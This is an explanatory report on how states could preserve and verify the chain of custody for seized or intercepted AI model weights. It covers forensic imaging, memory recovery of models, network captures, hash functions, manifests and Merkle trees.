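# Chain of Custody for Seized or Intercepted AI Model Weights

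## What custody of seized weights has to prove

A chain of custody is the record of who held an item of evidence, when and where they held it, and what they did to it. Police forces keep such records for weapons, blood samples and hard drives so that a court can check whether the item presented is the one collected at the scene. The same kind of record would matter if a state obtained the weights of an AI model and presented them as evidence that another state had trained it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in one or more computer files. Whoever holds a file can edit or replace it, and the new file may show no trace of the change.

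In such a dispute, the seizing party is the state or international body that obtained the weights, and the accused party is the state it holds responsible for them. The charge might be that the accused party broke an agreement limiting the training of large models, stole a company's model, or built a military system whose existence it had denied. The accused party will probably answer that the file is not what the seizing party claims, whether or not that is true.

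No government appears to have publicly brought a case based on seized model weights so far. The closest example is from September 2026. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The companies allegedly used millions of exchanges and requests, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). An American company can use its own logs of the requests it receives as evidence, whereas seized weights would come from the accused party's side and only the seizing party would have handled them since.

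### The files and how they arrive

Engineers save a trained model so that they can restore it later without retraining it. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes the saved model as usually a single file containing the architecture (the layers and their types) and the parameters, though a creator can also save only some parts. The format depends on the software. PyTorch files end in .pt or .pth, and Keras files end in .tf or .h5. Developers generally split large language models into several files because of their size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

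The files that accompany seized weights need the same protection as the weights themselves. To run the weights, an examiner needs the configuration, which lists the number and size of the layers; the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces for the model to process; and the code that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. With the wrong tokenizer, a fluent model produces gibberish. A seizing party could also make a harmless model look dangerous by changing the standing instructions in an accompanying file, without altering any weights.

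A working data centre may also hold checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, often with the data needed to resume it. Someone who only downloaded the finished model normally has no reason to hold a long series of checkpoints, so they can provide evidence of who trained the model that the final file does not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds the training data, the training logs and the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training) to the list of things an investigator should look for.

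The evidence the seizing party gets, and who else witnesses its collection, depend on how the weights are obtained. An inspector working under an agreement is best placed, because staff at the inspected site can watch the copying, sign the record and keep a duplicate. A raid yields whole machines, including their logs and deleted files, but seldom a witness whom both sides trust. Colombia was in this position in 2008 with the computers it took from the FARC guerrillas. A defector may bring only a logical copy, which contains chosen files without the rest of the device. The defector's word is then the only evidence of what happened to the files before the handover.

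Intelligence officers who copy files from inside another state's network may also have been able to write files there, so the accused party can say the officers planted what they claim to have found. Their agency will also want to keep its methods secret, which leaves a gap at the start of the custody record. An agency that intercepts a transfer between two sites has the same reason for secrecy, and its capture may be encrypted or incomplete.

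### Three questions and four objections

Seized weights raise three separate questions: whether the file is unchanged since the seizure, whether it came from the place the seizing party names, and who trained the model. These are easy to confuse, and an accuser benefits from the confusion because good evidence that the file is unchanged can seem to answer the other two questions.

Custody exists mainly to show that the weights are the same ones that were seized. Examiners compute a hash of the file, a short value that in practice changes if any bit of the data changes. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash years later and compare it with the original value.

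Proving where the file came from depends on witnesses, photographs, serial numbers and the machine's logs. A hash doesn't help, because examiners can compute one just as correctly for a file from their own laboratory as for one from a rival's data centre.

Proving who trained the model is harder still. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, so a server in one country may well hold a model from another. Edwards and colleagues found that most model files carry the name of the software framework in readable text near the beginning, but none of the programmer's own code, and they conclude that current methods can hardly tie such a file to a particular author. The training data and the history of the training process are often the best evidence of origin. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that these usually remain with the original developer,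 and if the accusation is true, that developer is on the accused party's side.

The accused party can raise four objections. To see what custody can do about each, suppose that the seizing party's record has no gaps, with a signature for every transfer and a hash for every copy, and that the reader believes all of it. Even this record proves nothing about the time before the first hash, meaning the earliest one that an outsider can date.

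*Alteration* is the charge that the seizing party took genuine weights and changed them, for instance by training the model further to add an ability its makers had left out. The perfect record disproves this charge for any time after the first hash.

*Substitution* means that the seizing party found one real model and presented another. The record rules out a swap after the first hash, but not one on the way from the server to the laboratory if no outsider had a hash by then.

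*Fabrication* means making a model, or the records around it, in order to accuse someone. Chain of custody offers almost no protection against this, because a forger can hash a forged file, seal it, and accurately log each transfer. The forger would not have to train a large model from scratch, since adapting an open-weight model costs far less. Watermarks, which are hidden signals that let a developer recognise its model later, do not prevent fabrication either. Edwards and colleagues observe that an adversary can still publish a new model under an authentic developer's name.

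*Selective presentation* is the charge that every file in the exhibit is genuine but the seizing party has held back others that would change the exhibit's meaning. Those might include a later checkpoint from which the developers had removed the dangerous ability, or a log showing that they built the model to test their own defences. If the custody record opens with a manifest, a list of every file taken with its size and hash, readers can see which of those files the seizing party is withholding, but not what it chose to leave on the server.

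### ISO/IEC 27037

Investigators who want to keep such a record can start from an existing standard. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 27037:2012, is the work of two bodies that write international standards, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It divides the first handling of evidence into four processes:

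- identification: the search for potential digital evidence, its recognition and its documentation;
- collection: gathering the physical items that contain it;
- acquisition: making a copy of data within a defined set;
- preservation: safeguarding the integrity or original condition of the evidence.

Officers who raid a site can collect the servers that hold the weights and acquire the data later, in a laboratory, with witnesses. Officers who break into a network can only acquire the data. *Standards and best practices for digital forensics*, a teaching text from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes the laboratory procedure. The examiner attaches a write blocker, a device that prevents any change to the original, then copies the contents and compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the original. If nobody can switch the system off, examiners copy from it while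 it runs, and they decide what to copy first by how valuable the data is and how soon it would be lost.

The standard also requires the handling to be auditable, repeatable, reproducible and justifiable. In ordinary forensic usage, handling is auditable if an outsider can check from the records what the handlers did, and justifiable if the handlers can defend their choice of method. ISO/IEC defines repeatability as getting the same test results in the same testing environment, including the same computer and hard drive, and reproducibility as getting them in a different environment, for example with another computer and operator. Reproducibility matters more than repeatability in a dispute between states, because the accused state has no reason to trust a result that comes only from the seizing state's machines.

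Spoliation is "making or allowing change(s)" to potential evidence that diminish its evidential value, and tampering is doing so deliberately. Because "allowing" covers carelessness, an accused party can attack the evidence as spoliated without having to show bad faith. Both definitions assume that the item was originally genuine, so they do not cover a forger who fabricates an exhibit and then preserves it unchanged.

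The standard also does not cover the analysis of evidence, and it leaves admissibility, weight and relevance to each country's law. It does not prescribe particular tools. It gives hard drives, phones, navigation systems, cameras and networked computers as examples of devices, and ISO/IEC describes the list as indicative. UNODC notes that the standard was not written with cloud computing in mind and that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, later published a guide to reinterpreting it for the cloud. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 27042, covers analysis and has been under periodic review since 15 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2015).

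The 2012 text of ISO/IEC 27037 is still the current edition. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), a guide to the standard, a 2018 review left it unchanged. ISO/IEC has published no new edition since closing another review on 3 December 2023. The American committee INCITS reaffirmed its identical national version in 2024, while the British standards body BSI lists its version as current but under review. New kinds of data can get their own standard. On 13 October 2026, ISO approved a project on evidence from blockchains, *Requirements for the identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of DLT-based digital evidence*. A similar standard for model files would be a natural step.

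### Forensics of AI models

AI forensics, the research field that might supply the missing analysis, is young. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered its first working definition: the tools and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They were thinking of accidents and sabotage, and of questions such as who should pay for the damage, but two of their sub-fields closely match the questions about seized weights. "Model authentication" means establishing whether a model is the genuine one. They thought hashing was more reliable for this than watermarks, which an adversary can forge. "Model ballistics", named by analogy with matching a bullet to a gun, means identifying what type of model it is and who made it. They also expected criminals to plant fabricated evidence to mislead AI investigations.

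Edwards and colleagues developed model ballistics further in 2022, but mostly as a research programme, and they wrote that the exact methods for establishing authorship and intent had yet to be worked out. By August 2026 Dehghantanha and Homayoun judged that the field had fragmented since its founding, with separate groups working on different kinds of system. They propose to organise it by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the model's history, grey-box access covers the logs and settings of a deployed system, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A party that seizes weights will often fall between these types because it has the weights but not the training data.

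Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 27037, do not describe weights and checkpoints in any detail. Weights are still among the easier items to preserve, because they are static and investigators can hash and sign them like any other file. Nobody has solved custody for things that keep changing, such as an AI agent's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list custody across organisational boundaries as weakly developed, and a transfer of evidence between hostile governments crosses one of the widest such boundaries. They present their own procedure as a starting framework, and nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

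### A rival state as the audience

This literature is written for settings in which someone with authority over both sides will eventually decide the matter. Baggili and Behzadan built their definition around the Daubert test, which American courts use to decide whether to admit expert evidence. Courts applying it ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want findings that can withstand challenge in court, before a regulator, or in a contractual dispute.

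In a dispute between states, there is usually no judge who can order a reluctant party to produce documents, so the seizing party can only ask for them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The accused state has no general duty to accept an expert's finding, and it has a motive to deny the accusation, since an admission could bring sanctions or end an agreement that benefits it.

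Courts also rely on a trust in officials that a rival government does not share. If a custody record has a two-hour gap, a judge may accept a police officer's sworn explanation. A rival government would see that officer as the accuser's employee and assume the weights were altered during the gap.

Custody can still be useful when the accused government will deny everything. Its denials are also meant for third states, which have to decide whether to support sanctions or a new inspection, and whose engineers can recompute a hash. The accused government's own leaders may not know what their laboratories have trained. Edwards and colleagues recommend that operators keep an offline, read-only database of hashes for the models they have in production. A government whose laboratories follow that advice could privately compare the published hash of a seized file with its own list within minutes.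 If the hashes matched, its leaders would know that the file is genuine, whatever they said in public. The lack of a match would be much weaker evidence that the file is fake, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

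## Copying weights from storage, memory and network traffic

Any hash that two governments compare is computed from a copy of the weights. The seizing party can make that copy from the drives that store them, from the memory of a machine running the model, or from network traffic while the files travel between two sites. Drives usually give the best evidence because they also hold traces of how the files got there, and examiners who doubt the first copy can make another. Memory may be the only readable source if the drives hold only encrypted data. Intercepted traffic is the weakest basis for an accusation because nobody can capture the same transfer again.

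### Copying a drive

The guiding principle in *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisitions* (2023), published by the American Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), is to change the source data as little as possible. Connecting a drive to a computer can alter the drive's data. According to Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, the operating system may mount the drive automatically, replay the file system's journal of unfinished changes, or index the files for searching. A write blocker prevents these changes. Examiners should record its serial number and the time they attached it, because even one file dated after the seizure would let the accused party argue that the examiners had been able to write to the drive.

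Investigators can make a forensic image of the whole drive or a logical copy of chosen files. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the American standards institute NIST, explains that only the image includes data left over from deleted files. Deleting a file usually only marks its directory entry as deleted, and the data stays in place until the system writes over it. Even then, some may survive in the unused space at the end of a block. For example, a 7-kilobyte file in a 32-kilobyte block leaves 25 kilobytes that may still contain part of an older file. The guide dates from a time when most computers had hard disks. Data centres now keep much of their data on solid-state drives, which often erase deleted blocks on their own, so an image may recover less of a deleted checkpoint than the guide suggests.

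A logical copy can also lose the files' timestamps and permissions, including the record of which user accounts could change the weights. SWGDE recommends using a container format that keeps this information or recording it separately. For images, it recommends the raw format or a widely used, well-documented container. That way, nobody depends on one vendor's tool to read the evidence, and a rival's engineers can use their own.

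A copy can be incomplete even when its hash matches the hash of the source. SWGDE points out that damaged sectors, and areas that the drive hides from the operating system, may prevent the tool from reading some of the data. The error log therefore belongs in the evidence, along with the drive's make, model and serial number, where it was found, the type of copy, the imaging tool and its version, the hashes, any photographs, the name and title of the person who made the copy, and the date and time with the time zone. In a data centre, it would be sensible to add the drive's position in its rack and a list of the other drives that share its data.

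NIST advises analysts to make a master copy and a working copy, analyse only the working copy, and store the original securely. Analysts can replace a damaged working copy by copying the master again.

### How long copying takes

One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Copying them takes about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second and 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes per second. Reading the source a second time to check the copy doubles the time.

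A checkpoint from the middle of training is much larger. Common training methods keep about 12 extra bytes for every weight, which would bring the same model to 14 terabytes. Copying it would take 3.9 hours at the faster speed or 39 hours at the slower one. A developer may keep dozens of such checkpoints. A complete image of a one-petabyte (1,000-terabyte) storage system would take more than 11 days at 1 gigabyte per second, although examiners can shorten this by copying many drives at once.

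A team that has only a few hours at a site can copy the finished weights but not everything on the storage system that holds them, so it will have to take the drives away or choose which files to copy. SWGDE accepts choosing files, which it calls targeted collection, when there is too much data to copy or the authority to search is limited. If something outside the examiners' control may interrupt the work, SWGDE suggests copying the most important data first.

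An accused party will see the choice of which files to copy as selective presentation. SWGDE asks examiners to document their preview of the files in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The seizing party could go further and save a listing of every file name, size and date in the store before copying anything. This listing takes up little space and, unlike a manifest of the copied files, shows what the team left behind.

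### Storage systems, encryption and running servers

This advice fits a single drive in a single computer, but large models are seldom stored on just one drive. A disk array cuts each file into blocks and spreads them over several drives. A network file system may spread them over many servers, with a separate machine that records which blocks belong to which file. An accurate image of one drive can therefore contain only scattered fragments of the weights. To rebuild the files from images, examiners need every drive (or enough of them, if the system stores spare copies), the order of the drives, the block size and the records that map blocks to files.

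It is easier to copy the complete file through the running file system. The accused party's own storage software then assembles the resulting logical copy, and no one can check that step later without the drives. Version 2.1 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* still warns that its practices may not apply to complex disk arrays or complex copying from live systems. Copying from a large training cluster would involve both, so a seizing party would have to justify much of its procedure without an established standard to cite.

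Switching off an encrypted machine is risky because an examiner without the key is left with only unreadable data. Some computers have a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that ties the drive's contents to that machine. SWGDE advises against removing an encrypted drive from such a computer, and notes that changing the start-up security settings can make the examiner lose the stored key. Examiners may therefore have to copy decrypted files while the system is still running.

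Decrypted files are weaker evidence than an encrypted image together with its key, because an outside laboratory has to accept the seizing party's word that they came from the volume. With the image and the key, the laboratory can decrypt the volume itself and check whether it gets the same weights. Examiners who can get the decrypted files, the image and the key should keep all three and record where the key came from.

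SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* cautions that any live collection, such as copying from a running server, can alter evidence and even create it. File dates may change, and the extra load can make the system unstable. The system may also modify data during copying, so that the copy mixes older and newer parts, a fault examiners call smear. The risk of smear is small for a finished model, whose files nobody is changing, but real for a checkpoint that the training software is still writing.

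Live copying often requires an administrator's account, which makes it easier for the accused party to claim that the examiners planted files. SWGDE recommends running trusted programs from the examiner's own media, using the lowest privileges necessary, and documenting every action in detail. In a dispute between states, the accuser's record of the commands it typed will not be very convincing unless an outside observer watched the screen.

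### What to collect besides the weights

The surrounding files are worth copying because a weight file alone contains almost no record of its history. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. The start of a GGUF file lists the model's architecture, the number of weights, their numerical precision, the maximum length of text the model can handle and the tokenizer's full vocabulary. These details help an examiner recognise the model, but they do not provide a dated record of its training, and anyone who edits the file can change them.

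The rest of the disk held far more information than the model file itself. Murtuza took images of clean Windows and Linux machines, installed one of three programs for running models (Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp), downloaded models, and took a second set of images to see what had changed. Ollama leaves manifests with a SHA-256 hash for each part of a model, and its server log can record when it loaded a model. LM Studio stores models in folders named after the publisher and the online repository, so the folder path still indicates where a model came from if the user renames the file. Some of this information can remain after the user deletes the weights.

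How much of a conversation remains on disk depends on the program. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each program on each system, shut the machines down, and searched the disks. LM Studio's files contained all ten prompts and all the answers. Ollama's history file contained the prompts typed at the command line but none of the answers. Llama.cpp left no prompts on disk when the user typed them in its interactive mode.

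For seized weights, a folder path that leads to a public repository would be strong evidence for the defence, since it suggests somebody downloaded the model. The seizing party should collect such records even though they could weaken its case, and an honest accuser needs to know about them before the accused does.

The experiment covered single workstations. Murtuza excluded shared servers and cloud systems, and assumed that the suspect was not a capable state actor using measures such as full-disk encryption or file shredding. That assumption may well fail when the accused is a state. The before-and-after method would still be useful on a larger scale. A laboratory could run common training software on clean servers, record the traces a real training run leaves, and compare them with the seized drives.

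Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of evidence also includes the deployed system's logs, the standing instructions in force, and the settings that route requests to a model. The table below adapts the list to the question of who trained the weights.

| Item | What it can help to show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Series of earlier checkpoints | Someone trained the model here instead of downloading it | Very large, and developers delete old ones |
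| Training logs and settings | When the training ran, on which machines and with which data | Often plain text that anyone can edit |
| Training data | A link to a developer who had access to the same data | Often stored elsewhere |
| Download manifests and folder paths | A public origin for the model | Users can move or delete them |
| Logs of the deployed system | When people used the model, and for what | Exist only if the operator switched logging on |
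| Standing instructions and routing settings | How the operator had set the model up | Change often, so a copy covers one moment |
| File-system records | When files arrived and which account owned them | Live access can change the dates |

A forger could produce any one of these items, but producing all of them with matching dates, file sizes and machine names would be much harder. If two items contradict each other, outside examiners have something specific to investigate.

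### Evidence in memory

Some evidence disappears while the examiners are deciding what to copy. Forensic guides therefore give an order of volatility, which ranks sources by how quickly they vanish. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, from the most fleeting to the most stable:

1. the memory of the AI chips, including the intermediate results of current requests;
2. the complete text that the model receives for one request, with its instructions and any retrieved documents;
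3. requests, answers and commands to other software while they travel over the network;
4. the server's main memory, with the state of the software that runs the model;
5. logs of requests and answers;
6. the collections of documents that the model can search;
7. the stored actions and memory of AI agents;
8. checkpoints and weights;
9. training data and the records of the training process.

Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first. In an investigation of who trained a model, this leaves the most useful evidence, checkpoints and training records, until last. These are stable unless someone deletes them, and staff at a raided site may try to. A team that cannot first secure the drives may do better to follow SWGDE's advice for insecure surroundings and begin with whatever matters most to the case.

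The weights appear twice in this order. The stored files are in the eighth layer, but a running server also keeps a decrypted copy in the memory of its chips until someone unloads the model or cuts the power. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery from that memory largely aspirational with current tools. That is fair for the intermediate results, which new requests quickly overwrite, but researchers have already recovered the weights of small models from chip memory.

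*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a system that reconstructs a model from two memory images, one from the computer's main memory and one from its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. Reconstruction requires both images because GPU memory holds the weights as long rows of numbers with no markers between layers, while main memory holds the descriptions of the layers.

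AiP first searches main memory for the Python program that was running the model, then finds the object in it that represents the whole model. It goes through the model's layers and records the name, shape and expected number of weights of each tensor (a block of numbers). Memory also contains remnants of discarded tensors, so AiP rejects candidates that have the wrong shape or a broken address, or that the program no longer uses. This should leave exactly one candidate for each tensor. AiP reads the numbers stored at that candidate's address, which may be in GPU memory. Finally, it creates an empty model of the same design on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

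The test covered 30 models, with five designs on each of six versions of the software frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30. The rebuilt models were as accurate as the originals. One image classifier, for example, was 97.3 per cent accurate both before and after recovery. Recovery took about one to 11 minutes for the PyTorch models and up to 5.9 hours for the TensorFlow models. Oygenblik and colleagues also took ten snapshots, five minutes apart, of each of two models during training, and the rebuilt versions again performed like the originals.

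If the rebuilt model is as accurate as the original, that is good evidence that the recovery worked, but a matching hash would be stronger evidence. The rebuilt model is a new file, so its hash probably won't match any on the accused party's own list. The memory images should therefore count as the evidence, and the rebuilt model as a result of analysis. Examiners should hash the images before extracting anything, and record when each capture started and ended, the order of the captures, and the tools and account they used.

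AiP needs a complete memory image. Secure enclaves limit what an investigator can capture, because even an administrator normally cannot read these protected areas of memory. If the developer wrote its own framework, the investigator also has to work out how that framework arranges its data before AiP can find anything.

### Recovering the code as well

An examiner who has all the weights may still be unable to run the model. Each layer's weights are inputs to a particular calculation, and developers often write their own code for some layers. Without that code, the examiner does not know which calculation to perform. Even ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, needs a definition of every non-standard layer.

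*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) illustrates the problem with a drone's image-recognition model. AiP recovered the model's 9.3 million weights in 34 layers, but the model would not run because it had custom layers. The drone's memory contained 59,054 functions, far too many to examine by hand. The paper's system, ZEN, picked out the 342 that belonged to the model.

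ZEN starts from the recovered layers and collects the code that refers to them. It then compares the design and the code with a library of well-known public models. The drone's model matched YOLOv5, a public object detection system, with a similarity score of 0.94. ZEN lists the differences and applies them as patches to a fresh copy of the public software, which can then run the recovered weights.

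The tests used 21 models, seven public ones and 14 customised versions of them. The largest, Llama 3, had 8.0 billion weights. ZEN identified the right base model and produced a working copy in all 21 cases, whereas ONNX without the recovered code worked for only one of the 14 customised models. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models because Oygenblik and colleagues did not have the original test data. They instead used 100 random text samples and checked by hand that the answers were reasonable.

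An accuser could easily overstate a ZEN match, because ZEN compares the models' design and code, not the values of their weights. For instance, it attributes Llama 3 to Llama 2, although Meta trained the two separately. People all over the world use software from the same public project, so an examiner can use a match to work out which code to download, but not to identify the country or company that trained the model.

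ZEN's assumptions are also hard to meet in a seizure. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the memory image, which an accused party would dispute. They assume a Python system built on common frameworks, with a known operating system and known GPU hardware. They also assume that no hardware defence, such as memory encryption, interferes with the capture. Many current server processors offer memory encryption, and a state hiding a model has good reason to switch it on.

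ZEN and AiP were both tested on computers with a single GPU. A model with one trillion weights is 125 times as large as ZEN's largest test model and more than 10,000 times as large as AiP's, which had about 94.6 million weights. At 2 terabytes, it would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a training run may use thousands of chips. For 8,000 chips in 1,000 servers, examiners would need 8,000 images of chip memory and 1,000 of main memory.

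The memory images would all have to come from nearly the same moment. Training changes the weights every few seconds or minutes, so images taken at different times would combine parts of different versions of the model. The examiners would also need to know which part of which layer each chip held. Neither paper attempts this. For a large model, memory capture is currently a more realistic way to preserve encryption keys and the state of the software than to obtain the weights.

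### What an intercepted copy can prove

A listener on a network records packets, small pieces of data that carry the addresses of sender and recipient. An analyst may be able to reassemble the files from this recording. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that data in transit is recoverable only if the capture was already running. Interception therefore depends on luck or on advance knowledge of the transfer, and the agency will want to keep that knowledge secret.

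**Missing packets.** If a packet fails to arrive, the intended recipient's computer requests it again, but a passive listener cannot. A typical packet carries about 1,460 bytes, or 730 weights at two bytes each, so a 2-terabyte model fills about 1.4 billion packets. A listener that missed one packet in a million would lack about one million weights.

If a network capture misses some packets, the analyst has to fill the gaps in the rebuilt file with something. A model with one trillion weights might well still run, but the file would differ from the one the sender transmitted and have a different hash. Packets carry sequence numbers, so the analyst can identify exactly where the gaps are. The custody record should list the gaps and what the analyst put in them. Transfer software often sends a checksum with a file, and a rebuilt file that matches the checksum has no gaps.

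Without the decryption keys, a recording of encrypted traffic proves little about weights. It can show that two network addresses exchanged about 2 terabytes on a certain night, which fits a large model but also a video archive or a backup. With the keys, analysts can read the contents. But in most encrypted connections both ends protect the data with the same secret keys, so anyone who has obtained them can also make a false recording that decrypts correctly. An agency that publishes the keys to prove its case therefore also shows that it could have fabricated the recording.

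**Clocks.** ISO/IEC distinguishes system time, which comes from a computer's own clock, from a timestamp, which refers to a common time reference. A recording made with a clock that is two minutes slow will not match the network operator's records, and the accused can present the difference as a sign of forgery. The people running the capture should compare their clock with an outside reference before and after, and record the error. If they correct the times later, they should also keep the uncorrected recording.

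**Origin.** Even a complete, readable and correctly dated recording proves only that certain data passed a certain point on the network. The addresses identify machines, which a third party may have rented or broken into. The transfer may also have been an ordinary download of an open-weight model. On a seized drive, logs, old checkpoints and file-system records could settle such questions, but a recording contains them only if the sender transmitted them too.

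NIST's reason for keeping the original drive is that analysts can copy it again. A network transfer can't be recorded again once it ends, so the first recording has to serve as the original, and any mistake in making it is permanent. The sender may still have the files but has little reason to share them. The closest substitute for a fresh copy would be a second recording, made at another point on the network by an organisation independent of the seizing party. If nobody made one, the network operator's routine records of traffic volumes may at least confirm that a transfer of the right size took place at the stated time.

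## Hashes, timestamps and signatures

Outsiders who examine seized weights will nearly always work from copies, which they can check against the original by comparing hashes. A timestamp adds a date to the hash, and a signature adds the name of someone who vouches for it.

### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function takes data of any length and produces a value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the most common hash function today, produces 256 bits (32 bytes), whether the input is a one-line settings file or 2 terabytes of weights. It reads the data in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running value, which becomes the hash after the last block. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash.

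There are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, so some different files must share a hash, which is called a collision. Finding one for SHA-256 by trying random inputs would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number, so two governments that compute the same SHA-256 hash from their copies can treat the copies as identical. A mismatch is less informative, because one damaged bit changes the hash as completely as substituting a different model would.

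ISO/IEC defines a verification function as one that checks whether two sets of data are identical, and adds that no two different sets should produce a match. It gives MD5 and SHA-1 as examples, but neither meets that condition any longer.

### Why MD5 and SHA-1 are too weak

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in August 2004, and a laptop can now produce one in seconds. Cryptographers later learned to make chosen-prefix collisions, in which the attacker picks two different files and adds a few hundred bytes of calculated filler to each so that both have the same hash. In 2008 a research team used this method and about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that web browsers would have accepted.

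States have used the method too. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program with a certificate forged using an MD5 collision that made it look like a Microsoft update. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame. ISO/IEC published its standard less than five months after the discovery.

SHA-1 lasted longer, until Marc Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google produced the first collision in February 2017, using about 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision and estimated its cost at about 45,000 dollars in rented GPUs, which an intelligence agency could easily afford.

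MD5 is inadequate between states, because the seizing party holds the weights before anyone else sees a hash. That party could prepare a harmless version and a dangerous one, add filler that gives both the same MD5 value, publish that value and decide later which version to show. A few hundred bytes of filler in 2 terabytes of weights would have no noticeable effect on the model. Some forensic examiners still defend MD5 because these attacks require control over both files, and nobody knows a practical way to match the MD5 value of a file that someone else made. That is a fair defence for a police laboratory that only wants to catch copying errors.

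The accused party could also prepare hash collisions in advance. If its engineers saved each checkpoint so that it had the same hash as a harmless file, they could answer an accusation by producing the harmless file.

NIST recommends SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or SHA-3, a later family with a different internal design. Nobody has published a collision for either family. In 2022, NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. For the government's most sensitive networks, the NSA requires SHA-2 values of 384 or 512 bits.

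An examiner can also compute several hashes. Bradford and Ray (2018), in *An Online Algorithm for Generating Fractal Hash Chains*, say that standard forensic practice is to use at least three well-known functions in case one or more fails. The benefit is small if the functions are alike. In 2004 Antoine Joux showed that a combination of two functions of the MD5 and SHA-1 type is barely harder to attack than the stronger of the two alone. SHA-256 with SHA3-512 is a better pair, and software can compute both while reading the drive only once.

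### Building a manifest

A single hash of a large exhibit is awkward in practice. If one file out of 400 arrives damaged, the hash no longer matches and nobody can tell which file is at fault. The seizing party should build a manifest instead:

1. Hash each file, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the code that loads the weights, and record its path, size and hash.
2. Read each tensor out of the weight files, hash its numbers in an agreed layout, and record its name and shape next to the hash.
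3. Cut the weight files into blocks and combine the hashes of the blocks in a hash tree, which ends in a single value called the root.
4. Hash the file list, the tensor list and the root of the tree together. The resulting 32 bytes stand for the whole exhibit.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), an open-source library that many developers use to sign models, can hash files and parts of files but not yet tensors. A seizing party would have to write its own software to hash tensors and publish it so that outsiders could reproduce the hashes.

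Tensor hashes are worth the extra work because they can still match after a file is converted to another format. Conversion changes the file's header, padding and tensor order, so the file hash changes too. A tensor hash stays the same if the agreed layout specifies everything that a converter might alter.

| Change to the weights | File hash | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one file into ten | Changes | Stay the same |
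| Lossless conversion to another format | Changes | Stay the same |
| Renaming the tensors | Changes | Stay the same if the name is outside the hash |
| Storing 2-byte numbers as 4-byte numbers | Changes | Stay the same if the rule widens all numbers first |
| Merging three matrices into one | Changes | Change, unless the examiner splits them again |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits each | Changes | Change |
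| Further training | Changes | Change for every tensor that the training altered |

Developers often round weights to make a model smaller and faster, a step known as quantization. The rounded weights no longer match an exact hash of the originals, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper, notes that each transformation requires a new measurement and a new signature. To connect a rounded copy with its original, an examiner has to repeat the rounding on the original with the same software and compare the result with the copy.

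An accused government can use tensor hashes to check a seized model privately against its own records, and can find a match even if its laboratories keep the model in a different format. Tensor hashes can also help the defence. If 280 of a seized model's 300 tensors match a model that anyone can download, somebody adapted the public model, and the changes are in the other 20 tensors.

### Checking part of a model

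Ralph Merkle invented the hash tree in 1979. To build one for 2 terabytes of weights, the software splits them into 500,000 blocks of 4 megabytes and hashes each block. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The software then hashes the leaves in pairs, which gives 250,000 values, hashes those in pairs to get 125,000, and repeats this until one value remains. If a round has an odd number of values, the last one moves up alone. The process takes 19 rounds because 2¹⁹, or 524,288, is the first power of two above 500,000.

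To prove that a block belongs to the exhibit, the seizing party hands over the block and the 19 neighbouring hashes on the path from its leaf to the root. The examiner hashes the block, joins the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the last step gives the published root, the block is genuine and in the right position. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 608 bytes long. Before hashing, the software adds one marker byte to leaves and a different one to pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a block of weights.

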